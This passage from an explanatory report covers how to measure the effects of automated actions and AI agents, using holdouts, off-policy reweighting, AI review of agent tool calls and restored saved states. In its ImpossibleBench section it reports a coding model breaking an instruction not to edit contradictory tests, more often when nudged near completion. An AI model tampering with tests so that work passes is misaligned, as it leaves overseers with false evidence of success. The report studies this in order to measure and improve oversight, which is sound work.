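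The chatbot increased sales by 16.3 percent. This estimate is imprecise because most of the 44,614 customers in the experiment bought nothing. A rough 95 percent interval, calculated from the average and spread of sales in the paper, runs from 5 to 28 percent. The estimate compares answering customers' questions with ignoring them, and a human worker might have increased sales by more. The platform reserved its staff for customers who had already bought something, so "no service" was a realistic baseline for this company.

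Where the existing process was better, the gains were smaller. Using generative AI instead of a basic translation to interpret search queries raised sales by about 2 to 3 percent. Adding AI-written product descriptions had a similar effect, even though nearly half of the platform's own products previously had little or no text. In advertising, where AI-written text competed with human-written text, the researchers detected no effect.

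The seven tasks also differed, so the choice of baseline can only partly explain these differences. Most of the systems wrote or translated text rather than acting on their own. The clearest exception besides the chatbot was an agent that contested customers' payment disputes on behalf of sellers. It raised the success rate by 15 percent compared with human staff, but that figure comes from the platform's internal team, and the researchers did not have the underlying data.

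The experiment on marketing messages needs the same correction as the canceled restarts. Only about 40 percent of customers in the treatment group received an AI-written message, because the platform was introducing the system cautiously. The effect on those who received one is therefore about 2.5 times the difference between the groups.

Fang and colleagues also checked product returns, the closest thing to a reversal in online retail. Return rates and customer ratings did not get worse, which is reassuring because a persuasive chatbot could have raised sales by talking people into purchases they later regretted. But the researchers could not have detected the increase in sales from return rates. They could measure it only by withholding the chatbot from some customers. One author worked for the platform during the project, and two others were consultants to it.

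### Alerts that some doctors never saw

Medical researchers have run similar experiments with automated alerts. Unlike an automated action, an alert affects a patient only if someone responds to it. The design is still close to counterfactual logging because software checks every patient's records in the same way, and a random draw determines whose doctors see the alert.

Several trials have tested alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Software can detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists, describes the first of these trials, which F. Perry Wilson's team ran at the University of Pennsylvania. Doctors received an alert for 1,201 patients and none for another 1,192. After seven days, the two groups did not differ on a combined measure of creatinine levels, dialysis and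 death.

The result for deaths alone was inconclusive. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* gives an odds ratio of 1.16, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.68. The alerts could have done anything from reducing the odds of death by about a fifth to increasing them by about two thirds. They also did little to change treatment, so they had little chance of helping. Doctors didn't refer significantly more patients to kidney specialists, and they didn't visit the linked page of guidelines more often.

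Wilson's team later ran a larger trial in six US hospitals, published in 2021. The results varied widely between the hospitals, according to *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle*. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that death rates in non-teaching hospitals were higher with the alerts than with usual care.

This is a serious warning, but it doesn't establish that alerts are dangerous in non-teaching hospitals generally. A trial in six hospitals can include only a few of these, and they may have something else in common that explains the deaths. It does show why an operator shouldn't assume that an alert is harmless because a person makes the final decision, since the alert may lead that person to order a treatment that harms the patient.

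Studies without random assignment have been more favorable. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten, seven of which reported better outcomes for patients, while three randomized trials suggested less benefit and possibly some harm. Part of the difference may come from some studies combining the alert with staff training or instructions for care. But comparing patients before and after alerts are introduced is also unreliable. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* found lower mortality after one South American hospital introduced alerts, but acknowledges that a larger number of patients whose injury stayed at the mildest stage may have contributed.

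*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with more consultations with kidney specialists, more dialysis and less use of certain painkillers after the injury. Kidney injuries were also less likely to get worse, but mortality was no lower. A hospital that judged the alerts by how often doctors responded to them would have seen a clear improvement, whether or not more patients survived.

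### What reversals and acceptance would have suggested

The studies withheld different things, and in each of them an easier measure would have given a different impression from the comparison.

| Automated action | What the comparison group got | Effect of the action | What the easier measure would have suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating, migrating and repairing Azure servers with disk-controller errors | Nothing | About 28% fewer interruptions, after months without a clear gain | A large and immediate gain, because 85% of flagged servers failed within a week |
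| Forcing VMs off Azure servers with cache errors and sending the servers for repair | A return to normal use | About twice as many interruptions | No harm, because nobody can reverse a completed move |
| Alibaba's service agent | A human worker | Shorter chats and lower ratings | Success in the 35% of chats that nobody took over |
| The retail chatbot | A message that service was unavailable | 16.3% more sales | No harm, because returns did not increase, but no gain either |
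| Kidney alerts | Usual care without an alert | No clear benefit, and more deaths in non-teaching hospitals | A benefit, because doctors consulted specialists more often |

In the extreme case of the soft reboot, none of the 51 attempts succeeded, so engineers had nothing to undo and the reversal rate would have been zero.

The easier measures can also make a useful action look bad. Workers took over 44 percent of the Alibaba agent's chats because of technical problems, but those customers gave about the same ratings as customers who had dealt with a person throughout. The main drawback was that their chats took about a fifth longer. Someone trying to improve the agent by reducing takeovers would probably have started with these chats, although most of the loss in ratings came from chats that nobody took over.

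## Can logged decisions replace a live holdout?

After finishing a holdout, an operator may think of a better rule, such as restarting only the high-risk servers. Testing it live could take months, but the operator may be able to estimate how it would perform from the existing logs, even though a different rule produced them. This is called *off-policy evaluation*. It is reliable when a random draw determined the logged decisions, but if an agent or an engineer chose them, the estimate depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

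### Reweighting the records

Suppose an agent proposed 1,000 restarts, half of them on high-risk servers. The gateway executed each high-risk proposal with probability 0.9 and each low-risk one with probability 0.5. A case ends well if the server has no outage. The operator wants to know how the rule "restart only high-risk servers" would have performed.

| Proposals | What the new rule would do | Records where this happened | Ended well | Assignment probability | Ended well, reweighted |
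|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 high-risk | Execute | 450 | 360 | 0.9 | 400 |
| 500 low-risk | Withhold | 250 | 240 | 0.5 | 480 |
| Total | | 700 | 600 | | 880 |

The analyst drops the other 300 records because their logged decisions differ from the ones the new rule would make. Of the remaining 700, 600 ended well, or 85.7 percent. This figure is too low because 64 percent of these records concern high-risk servers, compared with half of the proposals.

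*Inverse probability weighting* corrects the mix by dividing each outcome by its assignment probability. Each low-risk record then counts as two proposals and each high-risk record as 1.11. The new rule scores (400 + 480)/1,000, or 88 percent. In general, the estimate is

V = (1/n) Σ 1{aᵢ = π(xᵢ)} yᵢ / pᵢ,

where xᵢ is what the log recorded about case i before the decision, aᵢ is the logged decision, π(xᵢ) is the new rule's decision, yᵢ is the outcome and pᵢ is the probability of the logged decision. The term 1{…} is 1 if the two decisions match and 0 if they don't.

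The same logs can score other rules. If 235 of the 250 low-risk restarts ended well, restarting every server scores (400 + 470)/1,000, or 87 percent. But estimates from reused logs are less precise than those from a live test. The 95 percent interval around the 88 percent estimate is about 5 points either way, compared with 2 points if the new rule had handled all 1,000 proposals live.

### What the logs must contain

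The logs need the assignment probability of each decision, including any change that a safety limit made to it.

The choice also must not depend on anything that is relevant to the outcome but missing from the log. Taufiq (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, calls this condition "no unmeasured confounding". A random draw satisfies it. The condition fails if, for example, an engineer leaves a server alone because a colleague has just repaired it and the log doesn't mention the repair.

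Finally, the logged agent must have had some chance of choosing every option that the new rule might choose, a condition called *overlap*. An agent that always acts fails this test. Its logs contain no low-risk server that went without a restart, so there is nothing to reweight. The high-risk half still contributes 400 good outcomes, but the low-risk half could contribute anything from 0 to 500. The new rule's score could therefore be anywhere between 40 and 90 percent, and more records from the same agent would not narrow that range.

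Bottou and colleagues calculate separate intervals for two sources of uncertainty. The first interval reflects the sample size and narrows as records accumulate. The second reflects options that rarely or never appear in the logs, and narrowing it requires collecting data differently.

A very small probability is nearly as bad as zero. If the gateway had withheld only 1 percent of the low-risk proposals, about five withheld records would each count as 100 proposals. One more or one fewer outage among those five would move the overall estimate by 10 points. Bottou and colleagues cap the weights, either dropping records whose weight exceeds a limit or reducing their weight to the limit. This biases the estimate, but the analyst can bound the bias if the outcome has a known range.

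### The doubly robust estimator

Another approach is to train a model on the logs to predict how each case would end under the new rule, then average the predictions. This avoids large weights, but any systematic error in the model goes straight into the estimate. The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

V = (1/n) Σ [m(xᵢ) + 1{aᵢ = π(xᵢ)} (yᵢ − m(xᵢ)) / pᵢ],

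where m(xᵢ) is the predicted chance that case i ends well under the new rule's decision.

Suppose the model's predictions are too low. It predicts that 70 percent of high-risk restarts and 90 percent of withheld low-risk restarts will end well, which gives 350 + 450 = 800 good outcomes. Among the 450 executed high-risk proposals, 360 ended well, compared with the predicted 315, so the correction is 45/0.9 = 50. Among the 250 withheld low-risk proposals, 240 ended well, compared with the predicted 225, so the correction is 15/0.5 = 30. The total is 880, or 88 percent again.

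The advantage appears when the draw is uneven. About once in 25 experiments, the gateway would withhold 270 or more of the 500 low-risk proposals. If it withheld 270 and 259 ended well, plain weighting would estimate 259/0.5 = 518 good outcomes among 500 servers, which is impossible. The doubly robust estimate is 450 + (259 − 243)/0.5 = 482. Even with the pessimistic model, the interval in this example narrows from about ±5 points to ±2.3.

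The name refers to a second advantage, which matters when the analyst has to estimate the probabilities. If either the probabilities or the predictions are right, the estimate has no systematic error in large samples. For example, an analyst who thought the gateway executed high-risk proposals with probability 0.8 would get 360/0.8 = 450 good outcomes from plain weighting, instead of 400. If the predictions are correct, their errors on the records average out to zero, so dividing those errors by the wrong probability does not bias the estimate. With both the pessimistic predictions and the wrong probability, the estimate is 406, still close to 400.

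The method still divides by the same probabilities, so, as Taufiq points out, it remains noisy when the new rule differs greatly from the old one. It also can't make up for missing overlap or for reasons nobody recorded.

### Checking the method at Bing

Bottou and colleagues tested weighting on Bing's advertising system by varying the minimum score an ad needs to appear above the search results. For each page, the system multiplied this minimum by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74. After five weeks and 22 million pages, the team reweighted the records to estimate what would have happened under other settings.

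To check the estimates, they also lowered the minimum by about 18 percent on a separate, equally large slice of traffic. The measured ads, clicks and revenue per page closely matched the estimates. The randomization slightly increased the number of ads shown above the results but did not significantly change clicks or revenue.

One experiment could therefore replace many. The team could also use the same records to estimate the effect of a minimum that varied with the search query, which nobody had tried. But the intervals around the estimates widened sharply for settings outside the range that the system had explored. The team also randomized pages instead of users, so the estimates don't include how users and advertisers would react to a permanent change.

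Levy and colleagues used the same method to compare Narya's bandit with experiments with equal groups. If an experiment assigned migration with probability 0.5 and the bandit would have chosen it with probability 0.9, each migrated server gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each server that got the other response gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. They estimated that the bandit would have reduced interruptions by 14.4 percent in the experiments running in February and March 2020.

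That figure may be somewhat optimistic, because the bandit learned from the balanced data from those experiments. In live use, it would have collected less data on whichever response it chose less often and might have corrected its mistakes more slowly.

Levy and colleagues also estimated the value of switching responses to input/output timeouts when the better option changed. The bandit had 3.7 to 13.9 percent fewer interruptions than the two fixed policies. Giving each response a minimum probability also helps with such estimates, because it prevents the weights from becoming very large.

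In both cases, a live system had already randomized the decisions. The teams could use the logs instead of running further experiments, but the logs could not have replaced the original randomization.

### Learning from an old policy's logs

Microsoft tried to avoid random actions in Deoxys, a system that decides whether to reboot an unresponsive server or redeploy its virtual machines on another one. *DEOXYS* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) explains that the team considered choosing at random on a large scale too disruptive. They instead trained the system on 20,218 events that an older policy had handled in one month.

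The system uses *double machine learning*. One model predicts downtime from the server's diagnostic signals, and another predicts which action the old policy would choose. A third model relates the errors of the first two. Suppose the first two models predict 10 minutes of downtime and a 70 percent chance of redeployment. If the old policy redeployed and the downtime was 8 minutes, the errors are −2 minutes and +0.3. If unpredicted redeployments tend to come with less downtime than predicted, redeploying probably helps.

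This works only if the signals include everything that influenced both the choice and the downtime. That is more plausible for an automated policy than for an engineer, because the policy chose according to recorded signals. But if the policy always redeploys servers with a certain error, the logs contain no evidence about rebooting them. Zhang and colleagues report that the old policy's choices had some randomness, but it is unclear how often similar servers received different actions as a result. The lack of evidence could return when the team retrains Deoxys on recent events, many of which Deoxys itself handled.

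In a simulator, Deoxys had 14 percent less downtime than the best alternative. This result deserves little weight, partly because one of the paper's tables may be wrong. The same four figures (12.1, 6.4, 5.6 and 4.8) appear in one table as the four policies' downtime and in another as a measure of prediction error.

The main result, 53 percent less downtime than under the old policy, is much better evidence, and it comes from a live experiment rather than the logs. From February to June 2023, the team randomly assigned servers to Deoxys or the old policy and compared 802 events in one group with 845 in the other. This was less risky than choosing actions at random because engineers considered both policies reasonable.

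One small group of servers was always redeployed and another was always rebooted. Deoxys had 24 percent less downtime than the first group and 63 percent less than the second. Combined with the 53 percent figure, this implies that always redeploying would have reduced downtime by about 38 percent compared with the old policy, although it needs more spare machines. That seems to conflict with the model trained on the logs, which estimated that the old policy was wrong about a third of the time, mostly because it redeployed servers that it should have rebooted. The two findings could both be true, since the small groups had only about 100 events each and the policies may have waited for different lengths of time before acting. A team with only the logs would not have seen the discrepancy.

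### Thresholds in the agent's own rule

When an agent acts on a fixed threshold, its choices can be almost random among cases close to that threshold. Suppose it restarts every server with a predicted failure risk of at least 0.70. Servers at 0.69 and 0.71 are nearly alike, but only those at 0.71 get a restart. If the outage rate is sharply lower just above 0.70 than just below it, the restarts are probably the reason, provided nothing else changes at that score.

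*Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) extends this idea to rules that use many inputs. For each case, the analyst generates many slightly different versions of the inputs, runs the rule on each, and records the share that would lead to action. If the share is 0 or 1, the case is too far from the boundary to be useful. If it is in between, the analyst can compare the case with others that have a similar share but got the opposite decision. The analyst must be able to run the rule on any input, which may be difficult if the agent's model has changed since the decisions were logged.

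Narita and Yata applied the method to US relief funding for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, which depended on an eligibility rule. An ordinary regression, which compared hospitals that differed in more than their funding, suggested that each additional million dollars allowed a hospital to accommodate 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. After correcting for the eligibility rule, they estimated 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients, and they conclude that the funding had little or no effect.

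For a fixed rule, the method shows the effect only near the threshold. It could help an operator decide whether to move the threshold from 0.70 to 0.72, but it provides no evidence about restarting servers with a risk of 0.95. Those servers may benefit most, or they may have broken disks that a restart can't repair.

### Comparing warnings with tasks left alone

Some operators compare an intervention with past cases that look similar. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) describes Governor, software that monitors an AI agent and adds a warning to its instructions when the agent behaves in certain ways, such as taking 12 exploratory steps in a row. To estimate what would have happened without each warning, Governor looks up the success rate of earlier tasks that had similar features and got no warning.

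After Governor's launch, tasks with at least one warning succeeded 96.4 percent of the time, compared with 86.8 percent for tasks without one. This comparison is confounded because a task has to last long enough to get a warning. Tasks with warnings averaged 16.3 steps, and the others averaged 5.6. Deng notes that the failures without a warning mostly came in the first few steps, before any rule could apply. Tasks that ran for more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4 percent of the time. The warned tasks therefore did about as well as long tasks in general, many of which also had warnings.

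Matching on similar features can reduce this problem, but warned and unwarned tasks overlap little. Governor's rules are fixed, so a task that meets a rule's conditions gets the warning. The unwarned tasks used for comparison must either date from before the launch or differ in some way that kept the rule from applying. Governor also uses its comparisons to adjust its thresholds, so a biased comparison could lead it to give more warnings that don't help.

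Comparing all tasks before and after the launch avoids the problem of task length. Success rose from 88.1 percent of 101 tasks to 94.3 percent of 246, but the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 13 points. Deng acknowledges that the tasks or the user's behavior may have changed. The paper's average task lengths are also inconsistent, at 8.7 steps across all tasks but 22.2 before the launch and 14.0 after it. Withholding a random tenth of the warnings would provide a proper comparison with little downside.

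### Randomizing advice instead of actions

Sometimes the law or ordinary caution requires a person to make every decision. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show that an experiment can still reveal something about how an AI would decide alone, by randomizing whether the person sees the AI's advice.

The researchers applied the design to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either released an arrested person without a deposit or required cash bail. In randomly chosen cases, the judge also saw a recommendation from a risk-scoring algorithm. The researchers count as errors both releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime and requiring bail from someone who would have behaved well if released without it. Nobody can directly observe which bail requirements were unnecessary, because of the selective labels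 problem.

The random draw still lets us compare the number of errors. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group. Without advice, the judge releases 600 people who behave well and 150 who don't. With advice, the judge releases 620 who behave well and 160 who don't. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well, so releasing 20 more of them means 20 fewer cases of unnecessary bail. The judge also makes 10 more mistaken releases with advice, so the advice prevents 10 errors overall. The total number of errors in each group remains unknown.

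For the algorithm deciding alone, the experiment gives a range. These are the actual cases in which the judge saw no advice:

| | Algorithm recommended release | Algorithm recommended bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released the person | 510 | 195 |
| Judge required bail | 89 | 149 |

When the judge and the algorithm agree, they make the same errors, so only the other 284 cases matter. Outcomes are known for the 195 people the judge released. If k of them misbehaved, the algorithm would have avoided k of the judge's errors and made 195 − k new ones. The remaining 89 cases could change the difference in errors by at most 89 in either direction. The algorithm would have made more errors than the judge if k was below 53, whatever would have happened in those 89 cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by also using the cases with advice, where the uncertain group was smaller (70 of 948).

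The algorithm's advice did not significantly reduce the judge's errors, although the judge agreed with the algorithm 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it. The algorithm alone would have done significantly worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it would have required unnecessary bail more often. A large language model also did worse than the judge. These results come from interim data in one county. They also depend on the assumptions that the advice affected people only through the judge's decision and that one case did not influence the next.

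An operator could use the same design for the server agent by showing its proposals to engineers for a random half of the alarms. The results would give bounds on how many errors the agent would make without the engineers, and the agent would never restart anything by itself. But the design scores a decision only by what would happen if the server were not restarted. Like a shadow run, it can therefore show whether the agent finds servers in trouble better than the engineers do, but measuring whether restarts help those servers still requires a holdout.

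## How can the effect of one action inside a long agent run be measured?

The restart experiments had one action and one outcome per server, but a customer service agent may make ten tool calls before anyone knows whether it has solved the problem. Each call changes what comes next. Suppose the second call opens the wrong order. The agent then reads the wrong delivery date, offers the wrong refund and perhaps needs four more calls to recover. The effect of the second call includes all of these consequences, so it depends on what happens afterward. The mistake may waste a minute if a reviewer checks every later call, but the customer may lose an order if nobody does.

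Randomly deciding at the start of a run whether to use the agent can measure the effect of using it, but can't show which calls made the difference. Comparing runs with and without a certain call can't show this either, because the agent makes the call when it seems needed.

### A coin flip at every decision

In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomize whether each tool call within a run is reviewed. Each time the agent proposes a call, their software records the proposal and the history of the run, then flips a fair coin. On heads, another AI model reviews the call and can approve it, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. On tails, the software executes the call directly. The design builds on micro-randomized trials, which health researchers developed to test repeated prompts and other support.

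Earlier reviews may have changed the run, but at each new coin flip the reviewed and unreviewed proposals are alike on average. The software never withholds a proposal, so the experiment measures the value of reviewing an action, not of the action itself.

### Three different effects

Let Hₜ be everything recorded before flip t, and let Yₜ(1; π) be the final outcome if the reviewer checks this proposal and a rule π decides on all later reviews. Yₜ(0; π) is the outcome if the software executes this proposal directly, with the same rule afterward. The effect of reviewing at this point is

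b(h; π) = E[Yₜ(1; π) − Yₜ(0; π) | Hₜ = h].

Sawarni and colleagues average this effect over a group G of similar decisions, such as all proposed order cancellations. They estimate three quantities:

- **Effect with later flips**, τ(G; g): the effect of reviewing now if the coin flips continue. Here g is the coin-flip rule.
- **Effect without later reviews**, τ(G; 0): the effect of reviewing now if the software executes every later proposal directly.
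- **Policy gain**, Δ(G) = V(π_G) − V(π₀): the mean outcome when the reviewer checks every decision in G and no others, minus the mean outcome when there are no reviews at all.

Suppose an agent finds a customer, opens an order and cancels it, always using one call for each step. In 20 percent of runs it confuses two customers, and a review of any of the three calls would catch the mistake. Another 20 percent of runs fail in ways that no review can prevent. The success rate is therefore 60 percent without reviews and 80 percent with one or more.

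| Call reviewed | Effect with later flips (points) | Effect without later reviews (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Find the customer | +5 | +20 |
| Open the order | +5 | +10 |
| Cancel the order | +5 | +5 |
| Sum | +15 | +35 |

Reviewing only the first call raises success from 60 to 80 percent. But if the flips continue, a run whose first call goes unreviewed has a three-in-four chance of a later review, which brings its success rate to 75 percent. Reviewing the first call then adds only 5 points. Reviewing either of the other two calls also adds less than 20 points, because an earlier review has often caught the mistake already.

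The policy gain from reviewing all three calls is 20 points, but neither column adds up to 20. The right-hand column's total is too high because it includes the same rescue more than once. If a run contained two mistakes and success required fixing both, that column's total would be too low. In real runs, a review can also change how many calls follow, so there is no fixed list of effects to add.

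An operator deciding whether to review all cancellations needs to know the policy gain. The effect without later reviews is more useful for finding the decisions that matter most when an agent works unsupervised.

### What the reviews changed

Sawarni and colleagues tested two small models as agents, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, and used GPT-6 Luna as the reviewer. In τ-bench Retail, a simulated shop, each agent attempted 228 tasks ten times, for 2,280 runs per agent. With later flips continuing, reviewing GPT-5 nano's lookups increased task success, as did reviewing its changes to the database. Among those changes, the intervals were above zero for order cancellations and item changes but included zero for payment changes. Reviewing Claude Haiku 5.5's lookups had almost no effect on average, although reviewing its lookups of account details helped.

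ToolSandbox simulates a phone and gives partial credit for incomplete tasks. Each agent completed 3,096 runs. Reviewing GPT-5 nano's tool calls that handle time and calculations raised the score by 1.8 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.2 to 3.8. Among those calls, reviewing the ones that build a timestamp from a date and time raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6).

The timestamp result is worth testing in a new experiment, but it is weak evidence by itself. The analysis covers 49 overlapping groups, and if reviews had no effect, two or three of the 49 intervals would exclude zero by chance. Some estimates are also very imprecise. For the rarely used tool that converts seconds into hours and minutes, the intervals range from substantial benefit to substantial harm.

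The third benchmark, ImpossibleBench, tests the effect of a note rather than a review. Qwen3.5 Flash tried to solve coding problems, half of them with contradictory tests, and was told not to edit the tests. After each of the first five failed attempts, a coin flip determined whether the model received a neutral note or one encouraging it to break the rules. The analysis covers 1,218 runs.

| When the note arrived | Increase in rule violations (percentage points) | 95% interval |
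|---|---|---|
| After the first failed attempt | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth failed attempt | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| When fewer than half the tests passed | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| When at least 80% but not all of the tests passed | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

The agent seems more vulnerable when it is close to finishing. The difference between the first and fifth attempts is less certain, because its interval runs from about −1 to 13 points if we treat the two estimates as independent. The runs that reach a fifth failure also involve harder or impossible problems. A run that gets a neutral note after its first failure may still get a harmful one later, which can make the effect of an early note look smaller.

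Interventions meant to help an agent can also make it fail more often. *The Intervention Paradox* (2026) reports that intervening during a run lowered the success rate by 0 to 26 percentage points on tasks where agents usually succeeded. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks where the agent often failed, intervening raised the success rate by 2.8 points.

A simple calculation shows why. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils. The change in the success rate is

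pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d). If a reviewer rescues 30 percent of failing runs and spoils 10 percent of successful ones, reviewing helps only when more than 25 percent of runs would fail. For an agent that fails 10 percent of the time, the same reviewer would lower the success rate by 6 points. An operator who upgrades the agent but keeps the old reviewer should therefore measure the effect again. Sawarni and colleagues make a related point about their own results, since stronger models may already do very well on these benchmarks.

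### Why long runs need a model

If a fair coin flip determines whether each of ten decisions is reviewed, only 1 run in 1,024 has no review at all. If every one of the 2,280 retail runs had ten decisions, about two would show how the agent performs unsupervised. Weighting runs by the inverse of their assignment probability would make each of those count as 1,024 runs, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on them.

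The effect with later flips avoids this problem because its definition includes those flips. About half the decisions in each group go to review regardless of what happens later, and the analyst can compare them using the doubly robust estimator with known probabilities.

Reviewing less often also helps. If the reviewer checked each proposal with probability 0.1, about 35 percent of ten-decision runs would have no review, and 3.9 percent would have a review only at one particular decision, compared with 0.1 percent if a fair coin determined each review. However, there would be fewer reviewed decisions to learn from.

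For the effect without later reviews and the policy gain, Sawarni and colleagues use a *structural nested mean model*. It assumes that the effect of a review is a weighted sum of recorded features,

b(h; π) = f(h)ᵀβ,

where f(h) lists the features and β their weights. The retail model has 24 features, including which tool the agent proposed and whether an earlier call returned an error. It uses separate weights for four stages of the task.

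The estimation works backward. The analyst estimates the effects of reviews at the last stage, then subtracts those effects from the outcomes of runs that had them. For the effect without later reviews, the corrected outcome at decision t is

Y − Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹥ₜ₎ Aⱼ f(Hⱼ)ᵀβ,

where Aⱼ is 1 if the reviewer checked decision j and 0 otherwise. On average, this equals the outcome the runs would have had with no reviews after t. The analyst can then estimate the effects at the previous stage. Every run contributes, instead of only the few with no later reviews.

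This works only if the features capture how the effect varies. In the example with three calls, a review adds 20 points if there was no earlier review and nothing otherwise. A model that ignored earlier reviews would estimate every effect at 5 points, so it would put the gain from reviewing only the first call at 5 instead of 20, and the gain from reviewing all three at 15 instead of 20. The retail model records whether an earlier review changed a proposal, which probably captures much of this overlap.

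Sawarni and colleagues checked the model by running nine review policies directly, with 456 runs each. Both methods estimated a gain for every policy, and the direct estimate was inside the model's interval for eight of the nine. This is encouraging, although wide intervals make agreement more likely. The interval calculation also treats all runs as independent, even though each task appears ten times, so the intervals may be too narrow for predicting performance on new tasks.

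### If the software withheld the action

To measure the effect of an action rather than the effect of reviewing it, the operator could flip a coin to decide whether to execute or withhold each proposed action. The two effects could be very different. Suppose 70 percent of cancellation tasks succeed when the cancellation is executed. The task can't succeed if the software withholds the cancellation, so executing it raises the success rate by 70 percentage points. Reviewing the same call might raise the rate by 5 points.

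The 70 points mean little, because the benchmark counts a task as successful only if the agent makes the cancellation. A real shop could instead pass withheld cases to a human worker and measure whether the customer complains again within a month. The operator also cannot calculate the effect of executing a cancellation from the effect of reviewing it. An improvement of 5 points from review shows that direct execution led to an avoidable failure in at least 5 percent of cases, but it does not show how much good, if any, the other cancellations did.

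The agent may also repeat a withheld call, so the same draw should apply to every repeat, as in the restart experiment. If the agent instead finds another way to reach the same goal, that workaround is part of the baseline.

The analyst also has to specify what happens to later proposals. Suppose an agent moves customers off a server before restarting it. The move may protect them from an interruption if the restart goes ahead, but it disturbs them without any benefit if the software withholds every later proposal. When proposals are reviewed, the natural reference is an agent working unsupervised. When they are withheld, the operator has to choose between letting all the later steps proceed and stopping them all, and that choice can change whether the move looks good or bad.

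### Restoring a saved state

When the agent works in software that the operator can reset, the operator can measure an action's effect more directly. The operator saves the state just before the action, executes the action and lets the run finish. The operator then restores the saved state, executes the alternative and lets that run finish too. Comparing the two runs is the closest anyone can get to seeing both outcomes of the same case.

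Chenchen Zhang's *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) says the comparison is valid only if both branches start from the same state and use the same rules for later decisions, the same stopping point and the same scoring. The average difference between the branches is then an unbiased estimate of the action's effect under those rules. Changing the rules in both branches would change which effect is estimated.

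A text log can't replace the saved state. In a server version of Zhang's example, half the servers are running hot, but the log doesn't record temperature. The agent restarts only the hot servers, and no server has an outage. Perhaps every hot server would have failed without a restart, and the cool ones would have survived either way. Restarting every server would then prevent 50 outages per hundred servers, compared with restarting none. Or perhaps the hot servers would have survived anyway, and a restart would have crashed every cool one. Restarting every server would then cause 50 outages per hundred. The log is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether restarts help or harm.

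Giving the model the old conversation again doesn't restore the run's earlier state. Files and databases stay as they are now, and the model's internal state may differ slightly from the original. Chenchen Zhang recommends repeating identical branches to see how much their results vary.

Agents and their surroundings behave partly at random, so each option needs many reruns. To detect an increase in success from 50 to 60 percent at one decision, with the usual 80 percent power, the operator would need about 385 reruns of each option. Choosing between the options at random during the run requires no reruns, but it measures the average effect over a group of decisions rather than the effect at a particular one.

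Restoring an earlier state works for a code repository, a test database or a virtual machine with no outside connections. It doesn't work for people or markets, because an operator can't undo a customer's experience or return a market to its state before a trade. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, so researchers could restore the whole conversation, but they would learn only how the simulated customer reacts, not how a real one would. With real customers, the operator has to randomize actions during the run.

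### Testing scores for individual steps

Developers who train agents often want to know which steps deserve credit for a success. Reruns take a lot of compute, so they use *step-level credit* signals that take less. One is a score from an AI judge. Another, often called implicit credit, is based on the probability the model assigns to its own action when the run's outcome is added to its input.

Heady Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, tested such signals against restored states in ALFWorld, with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent. The main experiment examined four steps in each of 43 runs, or 172 steps. At each step, the software restored the state and tried the original action and four alternatives that the agent itself had generated. It continued each option 32 times, in two separate batches of 16, which made 27,520 continuations in all. The estimated effect of a step is

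p₀ − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄)/4,

where p₀ is the success rate after the original action and the others are the success rates after the alternatives.

In the second batch, the interval excluded zero for only three of the 172 steps. The other 169 may still have had effects. The intervals use a cautious method and had a median width of 59 percentage points, so 16 continuations per option were too few to detect most effects. The two batches' estimates had a correlation of 0.74, but their rankings of the steps had a correlation of only 0.33. A few large effects probably account for much of the higher figure. Even a reference built from this many continuations was therefore too noisy to rank ordinary steps reliably.

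An earlier version of the paper classified 30.5 percent of 1,768 steps as pivotal because their estimated effect was not exactly zero. With only three reruns per option, intervals excluded zero for just 24 of them. That version also concluded that none of the signals identified the important steps better than chance. The current version is more cautious and reports a median within-run rank correlation with the measured effects of 0.11 (interval 0.03 to 0.17) for the judge's scores and 0.02 (−0.11 to 0.08) for implicit credit.

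The judge's scores may therefore contain a little information about which steps matter, although they could just reflect the type of action or how far the run has progressed. In a separate comparison, the scores did not perform detectably better than one shuffled set of the same scores.

Some steps had no comparison because the model didn't produce four different valid alternatives in up to 300 attempts. This happened at 13 percent of the steps tested for Qwen2.5-7B and 27 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. An operator could force an action that the agent would never choose, but the result would have little bearing on how the agent behaves.

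Heady Zhang also tested whether the signals could help rescue 30 failed runs. The software went back to the step where the agent had been least confident and chose the alternative that did best in the first batch of reruns. It then measured that alternative in the second batch, so that a lucky first result could not inflate the estimate. Success was 8.5 percentage points higher than after repeating the original action (interval 0.6 to 20.6). The advantage over the same procedure at a randomly chosen step was only 3.3 points (−2.1 to 13.3). Trying alternatives helped, but the experiment was too small to show whether the agent's confidence helps identify where to try them.

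## When does a holdout mislead, and when should actions not be withheld?

When an operator can't restore a saved state, random assignment is the best substitute. It makes the two lanes alike at the start, but afterward they can affect each other, and the people working around them can make the difference between them harder to detect. A sound estimate can also go out of date or miss the worst harm the agent could do.

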